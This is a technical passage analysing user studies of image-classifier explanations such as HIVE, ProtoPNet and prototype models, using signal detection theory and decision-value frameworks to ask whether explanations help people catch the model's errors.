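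## What can an agreement task show about whether explanations help people catch errors?

An agreement task can show how readily people accept predictions and, roughly, how well they tell correct predictions from wrong ones. It can't show whether the explanations helped, because that requires a comparison with people who judged the same predictions without explanations. It also can't show whether accepting half of the wrong predictions was a mistake, which depends on how often participants had reason to think the model was right and how serious the consequences of an error would have been for them.

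Kim and colleagues use the agreement task to measure how much people believe predictions that come with explanations. They mainly use the distinction task to test whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The agreement task records people's answers, which do not always reflect their beliefs. Participants had four options and none of them was "I can't tell", so people with no opinion had to guess, and their guesses count as acceptances or rejections. The task does provide some evidence of whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Someone who can't will accept both equally often, so a gap between the two acceptance rates is a sign of some ability. Kim and colleagues treat the task this way on a poster about the study, where they give its goal as 100% accuracy and its baseline as 50%.

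### Separating ability from leaning

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, turns the two acceptance rates into one number for ability and another for leaning. It assumes that each explanation gives the viewer an impression between unconvincing and convincing. Impressions from correct predictions follow a normal distribution. Those from wrong predictions follow another with the same spread but, if the viewer has any ability, a lower average. The viewer accepts every prediction whose impression is more convincing than a certain threshold.

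Let *H* be the share of correct predictions that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means the person leans towards answering "correct".

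People who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. The *z* values are 0.62 and 0.09, which gives a d′ of 0.53 and a *c* of about −0.35. The table shows the same calculation for all six groups in HIVE. Its intervals are approximate, based on the published spread between participants and the assumption that each group's two acceptance rates are unrelated.

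| Photographs | Explanation | d′ | 95% interval for d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | GradCAM | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.41 | −0.52 |
| Birds (CUB) | BagNet | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 | −0.44 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoPNet | 0.53 | 0.20 to 0.86 | −0.35 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoTree | 0.09 | −0.27 to 0.45 | −0.37 |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.73 | −0.34 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 0.04 | −0.24 to 0.33 | −0.39 |

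Three of the groups could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent. The results for the other three are compatible with no ability to do so. The highest d′, 0.53, is still low. A person with that d′ who saw a correct and a wrong prediction side by side would pick the correct one about 65% of the time. The intervals overlap too much to rank the methods.

Every group leaned towards answering "correct", a pattern Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. But this hardly affected how many answers people got right. The ProtoPNet group was right 59.8% of the time, and with the same d′ but no leaning towards either answer, it would have been right 60.4% of the time. It would have accepted 40% of the wrong predictions instead of 54%, but also only 60% of the correct ones instead of 73%. Participants scored poorly because they could barely tell correct predictions from wrong ones,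 and being more sceptical would mostly have led them to reject more correct predictions in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones.

People who saw example images of the predicted class next to the heatmaps accepted nearly as many wrong predictions as people who saw the heatmaps alone. But with the examples, d′ was higher in all four comparisons and *c* was further below zero, so the similar number of accepted errors does not show that the examples were no help.

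| Photographs | Explanation | d′, without → with examples | *c*, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | GradCAM | 0.15 → 0.63 | −0.52 → −0.65 |
| Birds (CUB) | BagNet | 0.50 → 0.84 | −0.44 → −0.56 |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.42 → 0.63 | −0.34 → −0.47 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 0.04 → 0.56 | −0.39 → −0.46 |

On this analysis, the examples made people better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but also more inclined to call any prediction correct. These changes had opposite effects on how often people accepted wrong predictions and largely cancelled out, so a designer who looked only at that rate would have missed most of the improvement. If people who saw GradCAM heatmaps of birds with examples had been only as inclined to answer "correct" as those who saw them without examples, they would have accepted about 58% of the wrong predictions, not 63%.

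### How far to trust these numbers

These values mainly illustrate the method and are a poor measure of anyone's ability, because Kim and colleagues report group averages. Averaging people who differ in how readily they accept predictions makes d′ look too low. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1, but one accepts predictions readily (*c* = −1) and the other reluctantly (*c* = 1). The first accepts 93% of correct predictions and 69% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 31% and 7%. Their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only 0.62.

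The ProtoPNet group may have had this problem, since its members varied a lot in how many wrong predictions they accepted. If differences in leaning caused all of that variation, a typical member's d′ would be about 0.8. The true figure is probably lower, because differences in leaning should also have affected how many correct predictions people accepted, and that number varied much less.

Ten predictions are too few to estimate d′ for each person. Someone who accepts all five wrong predictions has an *F* of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. Researchers can adjust for this, but with only five predictions of each kind, the adjustment would largely determine the resulting d′. Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE's experiments for their small scale and for covering only two prototype methods, and Kim and colleagues list the 50 participants per study as a limitation. More predictions per person would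 improve estimates of d′ at least as much as more participants would.

The assumption that both bell curves have the same spread could also be wrong. Researchers could check it using the four-point scale, because each boundary between two answers acts as a separate threshold. They could calculate acceptance rates at all three boundaries and see whether these imply the same d′. That requires the number of people who gave each answer, but Kim and colleagues report only the average ratings. BagNet and ProtoPNet have almost the same d′ on birds, but the average ratings for correct and wrong predictions differed by 0.3 points for BagNet and 0.6 for ProtoPNet, so the yes-or-no analysis may miss a difference between the two methods.

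### What a sensible user would do when errors are rare

Half of the predictions in the trial were wrong, but ProtoPNet is right about 80% of the time on ordinary test photographs. A user who knows that usual accuracy has good reason to accept a prediction before looking at any explanation, and should reject it only if the explanation looks bad enough to outweigh four-to-one odds that the prediction is right.

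Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for such a user. If the aim is simply to get as many answers right as possible, and a share *p* of the predictions is correct, the best criterion is:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The logarithm is 0 when half the predictions are correct, so the best policy is to favour neither accepting nor rejecting. When 80% are correct, the logarithm is −1.39. Dividing by ProtoPNet's d′ of 0.53 gives a criterion of −2.6, which is so low that someone using it would accept 99.8% of the correct predictions and 99% of the wrong ones.

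So an ideal user, who made the best possible use of what HIVE's participants could see, would accept almost every error. Here, a wrong-acceptance rate of 99% would be the result of good reasoning from weak evidence, though it would normally look like blind trust. The table shows how informative the display would have to be for an ideal user to reject many errors if 80% of predictions were correct.

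| d′ | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 99.8% | 99% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 97% | 81% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 95% | 38% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 98% | 15% | 95.0% |

If HIVE's ProtoPNet group had accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, but 80% of the predictions had been correct, about 68% of their answers would have been right (0.8 × 73.2% plus 0.2 × 46.4%). Accepting every prediction would have made them right 80% of the time, so by this standard they were far too suspicious. People might become more accepting if errors were rarer, but that can only be tested by running the task with fewer errors.

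The formula can also be used in reverse, to find what share of correct predictions someone would have to expect for their criterion to be ideal. With ProtoPNet's d′, a criterion of −0.35 is ideal for someone who expects about 55% of the predictions to be correct. Across the six groups, this share ranges from 50% to 56%, close to the true share in the test. This doesn't show that participants had worked out the share of errors. When d′ is this low and the test has equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, leaning towards accepting or rejecting barely lowers accuracy, so participants had little reason to set their criterion well. But the acceptance rates don't show that participants were unreasonably willing to believe the predictions, either.

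It is unclear what participants expected, because Kim and colleagues don't seem to have told them how accurate the model was. *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* lists the study's steps and mentions the model's accuracy only in the final questions, when participants compare the model with one that gives no explanations. By then they had finished judging the predictions. The ProtoPNet screen on Kim and colleagues' poster also doesn't mention accuracy or the share of errors. On that screen, participants are told only that the model predicts "Species 2" and that all the prototypes come from that species.

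Participants therefore had to guess how many of the ten predictions were correct. They had seen one correct and one wrong prediction in the introduction, which may have led some to expect that half would be correct. Others may have assumed that a finished product usually works. Asking them beforehand how many they expected to be correct would have shown what they assumed.

### When mistakes have different costs

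The analysis so far treats accepting an error as no worse than rejecting a correct prediction. If it is *k* times as bad, the fraction inside the logarithm is multiplied by *k*. With 80% of predictions correct and a *k* of 4, the logarithm becomes 0, and an ideal user with ProtoPNet's d′ would accept 40% of the wrong predictions instead of 99%. For someone who intends to eat a mushroom the model has identified, accepting an error would be more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction.

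HIVE's participants earned $12 an hour, and the published procedure did not tie their pay to their answers. Their acceptance rates therefore depend on how serious they imagined each kind of mistake to be. A bonus for each right answer, with a larger penalty for accepting an error, would give everyone the same reason to be careful.

Real users also have more choices than yes and no. If 80% of predictions were correct and people answered as the ProtoPNet group did, 85% of the predictions they accepted would be correct, but so would 70% of those they rejected. A rejection would therefore not justify overruling the model, but it could justify asking an expert. Sending every rejected prediction to an expert would mean checking 31% of the photographs and would catch 46% of the errors, whereas checking 31% at random would catch only 31%.

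### Which conclusions the task supports

The table lists questions readers might want an agreement task to answer and what researchers would have to add to answer each one well.

| Question | Can the task alone answer it? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Do people lean towards accepting predictions? | Yes | Tell people how often the model is right, to see whether the leaning is reasonable |
| Can people tell correct from wrong predictions with this display? | Roughly | More predictions per person |
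| Do people respond differently to two displays? | Yes, if they judge the same predictions | Random assignment to the displays |
| Does having an explanation change people's answers? | No | A group that judges the same predictions without explanations |
| Is the explanation's content responsible for the change? | No | A group that sees unrelated pictures in the same layout |
| Would people do the same in real use? | No | A realistic share of errors, and pay that depends on the answers |
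| Do people understand how the model works? | No | New photographs for which people predict the model's answer |

The no-explanation control matters most for deciding whether explanations help people catch errors, because d′ alone doesn't show what helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The ProtoPNet group could have reached its d′ of 0.53 with help from the prototypes or from the photographs alone.

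The accept/reject experiment with dog images by Nguyen and colleagues shows why a control without explanations is useful. For ordinary dog labels, people's d′ was 0.47 and *c* was −0.44 without explanations, compared with 0.39 and −0.63 with nearest neighbours. The neighbours apparently made people more willing to accept labels but no better at telling which were right. Without the control, the d′ of 0.39 might have been mistaken for evidence that the neighbours helped. On ImageNet, d′ was 1.34 without explanations and 1.58 with neighbours, while *c* changed little. Chance could account for both changes in d′, but the contrast between dogs and ImageNet fits the earlier finding that neighbours did harm only where people couldn't see the differences for themselves.

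Comparisons between displays avoid this problem if everything else stays the same. HIVE's comparison of heatmaps with and without example images nearly meets this condition, because both versions explain the same model. Its comparisons between explanation methods don't meet it, because the model also differs.

The layout could also affect the leaning. The ProtoPNet screen on the poster lists the two "correct" answers above the two "incorrect" ones, and some people tend to pick from the top of a list. Reversing the order for half of the participants would show whether this contributed to the negative values of *c*.

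It is hard to infer from an agreement task whether people understood an explanation. In an early version of their paper, Kim and colleagues presented the task as a way to check whether explanations were understandable, and planned it only for the two prototype methods. They left out heatmaps because a heatmap is meant to show faithfully what the model did, which may conflict with what people find agreeable. The same conflict exists for prototypes. If a model has confused one species' wing with another's, a faithful explanation shows two wings that don't quite match. A person who understands the model may answer "incorrect" because the wings differ, or "correct" because the wings look alike to them.

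### Measuring what an explanation is worth

HIVE doesn't fully specify the decision people are supposed to make, and the missing control and the unstated share of errors are both part of this problem. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to specify the decision. They treat an explanation as information, and define its value as how much it can improve a particular decision.

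Their method starts with the available actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before any other information arrives. In an agreement task, the actions are accepting and rejecting the prediction, and the states are a correct prediction and a wrong one. Counting right answers gives one point for accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. The probability that a prediction is correct is 50% in HIVE's trial and about 80% for ProtoPNet's ordinary predictions.

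The lowest sensible standard of comparison is what Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, the best average score anyone could get from the probabilities alone. In HIVE's trial, the baseline happens to be 50%, the same as guessing, because of the trial's design. With the natural share of errors, the baseline would be 80% while random guessing would still score 50%, so "better than chance" would be a very low standard.

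Guo and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of value:

- The theoretic value is the gap between the rational baseline and the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information about each case.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the possible improvement that people's own decisions don't already capture. To estimate it, researchers collect decisions made without explanations and work out how well an ideal decision-maker could do with those decisions as the only clue.
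- The behavioural value is the average score of people who have the explanation minus the average score of people who don't, with people assigned to the two groups at random.

The behavioural value is the difference between two quantities, and HIVE provides only the first. HIVE also has no decisions made without explanations, which are needed to estimate the human-complementary value.

Researchers can use the theoretic value even before they recruit participants. In HIVE's trial, perfect information would raise the score from 50% to 100%, whereas with natural errors it would raise the score from 80% to 100%. The agreement task therefore gives explanations far more room to improve decisions than ordinary use does, and a gain measured in the trial would probably be smaller outside it.

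People can also do worse than the rational baseline, as the ProtoPNet group would have done if 80% of predictions had been correct. Suppose an explanation raised people's score from 60% to 68% in that setting. A researcher could truthfully report an eight-point gain, although people would have gained twenty points by ignoring the explanation and accepting every prediction. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of poor task design, because just telling people the probabilities could improve their decisions.

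Their framework also implies that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. A program computes the explanation from the image and the prediction, and an ideal decision-maker already has both and uses them perfectly. Explanations can therefore help only because people use this information imperfectly. For example, a prototype might draw someone's attention to a wing bar they had overlooked in the image.

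This result doesn't quite apply to HIVE, because participants saw the photograph but not the name of the predicted species. The prototypes were their only clue to what the model had predicted. An expert could have worked out the species from the patches. Part of the prototypes' value in the test may therefore come from replacing a label that real users would normally see, and the test can't measure what the explanation adds to that label.

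Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, using four kinds of explanation. Two were examples: the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with a different one. The other two, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. On their own, the examples contained more information about the right decision than LIME or SHAP did. But all four contained far less than the patient's full data, so a doctor would still need to find most of the useful information elsewhere. No doctors took part in this analysis, and Guo and colleagues warn that explanations with more information may not be the ones that help people most.

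They also reanalysed two earlier text-based experiments with people. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11), and highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). These intervals overlap heavily. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so something other than the highlighted words must have produced that gain. A control group without explanations would not have revealed this, so testing whether an explanation's content helps requires a separate group that sees irrelevant material.

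In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what was reflected in the decisions people made without them, so the researchers could have predicted the poor result from a small pilot. The same pilot would be useful for image experiments, because if people who see only the photograph and the label already catch most of the errors that similar images could expose, no display of similar images will make much difference.

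Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help decisions only if people can use them to verify the AI's recommendation. An explanation could also help indirectly, for example by giving people reason to doubt the model and use their own knowledge instead. An agreement task with lay participants and hidden names would rarely detect that kind of help, because participants would have very little knowledge to use.

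### Could language models stand in for the participants?

These extra groups take time and money, though not always much. Kim and colleagues paid about $70 for one study with 50 people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could replace human participants. They adapted five published experiments on explanations and gave the tasks to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They then compared the models' rankings of the explanations with the original participants' rankings.

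The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Kenny and colleagues don't claim that the scores match. They compare miscalibrated language models to two faulty thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The model ranks two explanations correctly as long as its errors in scoring them differ by less than the true gap between them.

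A language model can rank displays correctly and still give acceptance rates far from the human ones. Suppose people accept 54% of the wrong predictions with one display and 67% with another, while a language model accepts 5% and 10%. The model is off by 49 points for the first display and 57 for the second. It still ranks the displays correctly because these errors differ by 8 points, less than the true gap of 13. But anyone who took its 10% for the human rate would conclude that people catch 90% of the errors with the second display, when they catch only 33%. Sensitivity and the response criterion also depend on the actual rates, so a language model that gets only the ranking right can't be used to estimate them.

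The evidence for the rankings is also weaker in the experiment most relevant here, which tested reliance on AI advice. Participants guessed from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, under three conditions. All 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly. One produced a tie, and nine swapped two neighbouring conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, and three of them would correlate positively with the human ranking.

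The control condition in that experiment showed neither the AI's prediction nor an explanation. As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, a difference from this control reflects the prediction and the explanation together. Like an agreement task, this comparison can't isolate what the explanation added.

None of the five experiments involved explanations of an image classifier, and birds could pose a particular difficulty. When Kenny and colleagues had the models identify people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Similarly, a model that recognises the species in a photograph could reject a wrong prediction without relying on the prototypes, something HIVE's lay participants could hardly ever do. Asking the same model repeatedly also doesn't reproduce the differences between people, which were large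 in the prototype groups.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement human experiments, for instance to choose which displays to test on people. They found that models reproduced a human ranking more reliably when the human results were further apart. A display that doubled the number of errors people caught might therefore show up in a pilot with language models, but the nine-point rise in wrong acceptances among people who saw nearest neighbours of dogs could easily be too small to show up.

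## Do people find the right answer when they compare explanations for several classes?

People usually beat chance when the model has classified the photograph correctly. When the model is wrong, people who compare heatmaps for four classes barely beat chance. The evidence on prototypes doesn't cover the models' mistakes, because Kim and colleagues used this test only on birds that the prototype models had classified correctly.

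### Why ask people to choose among four?

Kim and colleagues treat the distinction task as HIVE's main test of whether explanations are useful. They also expected it to reduce confirmation bias, because people have to weigh several explanations at once.

Participants choose among four species without knowing which one the model predicted, so they can't simply accept its prediction. Someone who ignores the pictures can expect to score about 25% whether the model was right or wrong.

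A drawback of this format is that participants can't say that none of the explanations fits, and the right species is always among the four, which can't be guaranteed in real use. Getting a misclassified photograph right also takes more than noticing the model's error, because the participant has to choose the true species over two other wrong ones. Someone guessing at random would pick the model's wrong answer only a quarter of the time, so a score of 25% on these photographs doesn't mean that people believed the model the other 75% of the time.

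ProtoTree needed a different version of the task because it explains a prediction with a single path through a tree. Participants saw all but the model's last two decisions and made those two themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Two yes-or-no decisions lead to one of four species, so random guessing is again correct 25% of the time.

### Results for correct and wrong predictions

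The table shows how often people found a bird's true species. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations, with 50 participants per method.

| Explanation | Model correct | 95% interval | Model wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 62–81% | 26.4% | 21–32% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 38–54% | 32.0% | 26–38% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 46–63% | not tested | |
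| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 29–38% | not tested | |

All four groups did better than chance when the model was correct, but the ProtoTree group only narrowly. If the two decisions in the ProtoTree task were equally hard and independent, people got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the classifier mislabelled a bird, people who saw GradCAM heatmaps did no better than guessing, and people who saw BagNet heatmaps did only slightly better. On ImageNet, people's accuracy also fell when the classifier was wrong, from 51.2% to 30.0% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 26.0% with BagNet. Neither of the lower figures is reliably above the 25% expected from guessing.

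Kim and colleagues summarise participants' accuracy on the task as only 40%, close to the plain average of the ten results for birds and ImageNet (41%). People found the right class about 49% of the time when the model was correct and 29% of the time when it was wrong. This difference is lost in the average, but it matters most to someone relying on the model.

ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, so Kim and colleagues ran a second version in which they told participants each photograph's label. Accuracy on correctly classified photographs fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The team suggests that the label may have led people to favour heatmaps that covered the named object neatly. Participants still couldn't see the names of the four candidate classes, so knowing that a photograph showed a toaster didn't tell them which heatmap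 was the explanation for "toaster".

### The model's answer and the right answer

Participants who compared heatmaps had to identify the true class and also say which of the four classes they thought the model had predicted. The two answers are the same only when the model is correct, and in those cases people did about equally well on both questions. With GradCAM on birds, they found the true species 71.2% of the time and the model's prediction 69.2% of the time.

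| Misclassified photographs | Explanation | Found the true class | Found the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | GradCAM | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | BagNet | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 26.0% | 34.0% |

With GradCAM on birds, people were twice as good at identifying the model's wrong prediction as at identifying the true species. Perhaps most of them chose the most convincing heatmap for both questions. If everyone had done so, they would have chosen the wrong prediction's heatmap 54% of the time, the true species' heatmap 26%, and each of the other two about 10%. The averages can't confirm this, because they don't show how often the same person gave the same answer to both questions.

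Kim and colleagues suggest that people did worse on misclassified photographs because explanations for wrong predictions may be less coherent and convincing. The GradCAM results give this some support, since people also found it harder to identify the model's prediction when it was wrong. But their score on this task fell by only 16 points, while the share who found the true species fell by 45. Much of the larger drop could have occurred simply because the strongest heatmap no longer belonged to the right species.

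Identifying BagNet's prediction should have been easy, because participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They did so for 50.4% of the correctly classified birds and 30.0% of the misclassified ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people. Anyone who can't tell from the heatmaps which class the model predicted has little chance of using them to question that prediction.

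### What the prototype scores measure

The model predicts the species with the highest total score. A participant who picks the species with the best-looking matches will therefore choose the same species as the model whenever their judgements of similarity agree with its scores. Their answer will then be right if the model classified the photograph correctly and wrong if it did not.

Someone who judged similarity exactly as ProtoPNet does would score 100% on the photographs that Kim and colleagues used, which the model classified correctly, and 0% on photographs it misclassified. Over an ordinary mix of photographs, this person would be right about 80% of the time, as often as the model, and would catch none of its errors.

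ProtoPNet's 54.5% therefore shows how well people could pick out the model's predicted species by eye. It is evidence that people can see and use something in the patches, but not that the patches help them catch errors. If people had followed the matches equally closely on misclassified birds, they would have chosen the model's wrong species 54.5% of the time, leaving about 15% for each of the other three, including the true one. In practice, people would probably choose the true species more often than that, because it also has good matches when the model only narrowly gets a bird wrong.

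GradCAM's results suggest that people who can find the right class by comparing explanations will not necessarily recognize a wrong prediction. People who compared GradCAM heatmaps had the highest score of any group on correctly classified birds, but in the agreement task, the GradCAM group for birds accepted the most wrong predictions.

For ProtoPNet, researchers could fill the gap with the design that Kim and colleagues used for heatmaps, by showing the model's top three species and the true one. Participants would have to compare up to 40 pairs of patches for each photograph, which is a lot of work. ProtoTree would need a new design, because if the model took a wrong turn early in the tree, the true species might not be among the four that a participant can still reach.

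### How people guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's predictions

In an experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, people did far better with ProtoPNet. They looked at ten prototypes and guessed the model's prediction correctly 96% of the time.

The team ranked all of a model's prototypes by how strongly they responded to a photograph and kept the top ten, regardless of class. Participants saw each prototype beside the region it matched, with its class number and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the strongest match and proportionally lower for the others. The instructions explained that the AI chooses a class according to how similar its prototypes are to the photograph and how often they appear. Participants then guessed which class number the AI had chosen, and they earned a reward only if they did clearly better than random guessing.

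Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, whether or not that decision was right. Across five models and 607 sets of prototypes, people guessed the following shares of the predictions:

| Model | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape | 89.9% |
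| SPARROW, trained to learn more distinct prototypes | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

Participants could often work out the answer without looking at the pictures. Suppose six of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, with confidences of 100%, 97%, 93%, 90%, 88% and 85%, and the other four belong to class 40, with 95%, 91%, 86% and 80%. Class 12 has more prototypes and a higher total (553 against 352), so it is the sensible guess. ProtoPNet does almost the same addition, and the study only used photographs for which the remaining prototypes wouldn't change the result.

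ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, so participants saw three class numbers for each prototype. They had up to thirty numbers to tally and couldn't tell how much each prototype counted towards each class. The low score may be due as much to this display as to ProtoPool itself. But the selection of photographs favoured ProtoPool, because the experiment included only the decisions that ten prototypes can reproduce, which make up just 12% of its decisions on birds.

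A person could score 96% without catching any of the model's errors, because Davoodi and colleagues compared each guess with the model's prediction, not with the true class. If the model predicts class 12 for the bird in the example but the bird belongs to class 40, the right answer in this test is still 12. Suppose two people each correctly guess 96 of the model's 100 predictions, 20 of which are wrong. Both score 96%, even if one believes every prediction and the other spots all 20 errors, because Davoodi and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the model was right.

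The experiment does show whether people can follow how a model reaches its decision, as it was designed to. The display might also help people catch errors, because it can show the prototypes of rival classes. In the example, the four strong matches from class 40 show that the model had a serious alternative. To test whether the display helps people catch errors, a study would have to ask participants which class is correct, or whether they would accept the prediction.

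The 96% result is also compatible with HIVE's 54.5%. Participants in HIVE had to compare patches by eye, whereas those in the other experiment could read class numbers and confidences, had a financial reason to do well, and had first passed a qualification test. The gap is most likely because people find it easier to add up a model's scores than to reproduce them by eye. This would fit the team's separate finding that people judged only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be close.

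### Are the objections to HIVE fair?

Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments partly to avoid what they saw as flaws in HIVE, including its hidden activation scores. ProtoPNet's developers intended users to see these scores, so HIVE can't show how people would do when using it as intended. But if participants in the distinction task had seen the scores, they could have added them up and ignored the pictures. Researchers have to hide the scores from at least one group to find out whether the pictures themselves are informative. They could then compare that group with one that sees the scores to find out what the scores add.

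Their objection to splitting the prototypes by class is fair for the agreement task but weaker for the distinction task, where participants saw the prototypes of four species. Grouping by species also suits ProtoPNet, which scores each species mainly on its own prototypes. It would misrepresent how ProtoPool works, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that model.

Davoodi and colleagues' distrust of graded ratings applies to HIVE's similarity ratings but not to its distinction results, because participants in the distinction task picked one of four species. Davoodi and colleagues also asked participants for choices in their own experiments.

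They also argue that HIVE assumes each piece of an explanation makes sense by itself. A prototype may mark a patch of background instead of part of a bird, for instance. Participants will then find it harder to choose well, and the distinction score will rightly fall, because a real user would have the same difficulty. But we can't tell from the score whether people struggled because the prototypes were meaningless, the matches were poor, or the species looked alike. Davoodi and colleagues ran separate experiments on the prototypes, the matches and the decision, which is a better way to find out what needs fixing.

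Their most important disagreement with HIVE is over whether to score lay people's answers against the true species. Scoring them against the model's prediction instead makes the task easier for people who don't know birds, but it can't show whether they notice the model's errors. To measure that, researchers have to compare the answers with the true species, even if participants find the task very hard.

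Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of their decision experiment. They consider HIVE's two tasks adequate for this model because both follow its tree, and they say Kim and colleagues found the tree structure interpretable. But that finding concerned the simple fruit tree that participants practised on. With real ProtoTree explanations, participants didn't reliably beat guessing in the agreement task, and in the distinction task they beat it reliably but only narrowly.

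### What newer prototype studies ask

Three recent papers on prototype models include user studies. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues let people split prototypes that mix several visual features. In May 2026, Borycki and colleagues tested ProDG, which creates prototypes with an image generator. *DisParQ* (October 2026) presents a model that learns parts of objects without class labels.

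| Study | What people did | What it tests | Did people judge wrong predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski and colleagues | Judged whether a prototype shows one feature or several | Recognition of a consistent feature | No |
| Borycki and colleagues (ProDG) | Rated prototypes and chose the set that best fits a photograph | Matching | None reported |
| *DisParQ* | Rated consistency and found the region that matches a prototype | Recognition and matching | No |

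Michalski and colleagues built on PIP-Net, which shows about ten patches for each prototype. The patches for one prototype sometimes show different features, such as birds' heads and wings. The team recruited 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, and showed them the ten prototypes that an algorithm had ranked as most inconsistent. Participants who agreed that a prototype was inconsistent sorted its patches into two concepts. The program then split the prototype to match, and participants said whether the new versions were more consistent.

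They said yes for 88% of the split bird prototypes, 84% of those for cars and 80% of those for pets. Each person was judging the result of their own sorting, which may have made them generous. The birds' body-part annotations provide more objective support. When the algorithm did the sorting, the average share of patches showing a prototype's most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy.

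Michalski and colleagues cite HIVE for the concern that people misinterpret prototypes. Clearer prototypes are a reasonable response, but they may not make errors easier to catch. If a model mistakes one species for another because their wings look alike, a clearer "wing" prototype may make the mistake more persuasive.

In the ProDG question closest to HIVE's distinction task, people chose between two kinds of explanation for a photograph. One kind used prototypes from the classes whose names activated the model most strongly, and the other used prototypes from random classes. On ImageNet, people chose the first kind 73% of the time. They did less well on birds, as Borycki and colleagues expected, because the species look so similar.

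Even on ImageNet, the comparison was probably much easier than the one a user faces when the model makes a mistake. A class picked at random from 1,000 usually looks nothing like the photograph, whereas a wrong prediction is the class that the model scored as the best match. If the model's top class is wrong, choosing it over a random class would still count as a success in this test. The study also used only three photographs from each collection, so one unusually easy or difficult photograph could have shifted the result considerably.

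The *DisParQ* study was larger, with 120 people who each answered 42 questions. In half of the questions, they rated how consistently a prototype showed the same feature. In the other half, inspired by HIVE, they saw a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that matched the prototype or answered "none of the above".

People chose the right region 69% of the time for the new model, 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for CFM, a model that names its concepts with words. Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time. On birds alone, the new model's lead over PIP-Net (65.0% against 63.6%) wasn't significant.

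The right answer in this test is the region where the model located the prototype. A high score therefore means that people choose the same part of the image that the model matched. They could score perfectly on misclassified birds, because finding the matched wing doesn't require knowing whether the predicted species is correct.

Researchers at Jagiellonian University in Kraków worked on all three papers, so the papers may not represent the whole field. In the earlier studies of InfoDisent and EPIC, researchers there asked people whether predictions were right, and the results for birds were poor. The newer studies measure qualities that may help people understand a model, but they can't show whether those results would now be better.

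*DisParQ* could have tested this with much of the same material. It sampled its test images at random, so the model had presumably misclassified some. For each image, it could have shown participants the predicted class and the four most important prototypes, then asked whether the prediction was correct.

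## Which ways of showing similar images help people reject wrong predictions?

People reject more wrong predictions when a display marks the parts the model matched, includes similar images from rival classes, or shows typical members of the predicted class instead of the closest ones. But a display can have this effect just by making people more likely to reject any prediction, right or wrong. Marking the matched parts of birds seems to have done only that. Showing similar images from several species also mainly made people more sceptical, though it may have improved their judgement a little. The best evidence that people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones comes from two experiments that didn't use photographs, one with unfamiliar numerals and one with house prices.

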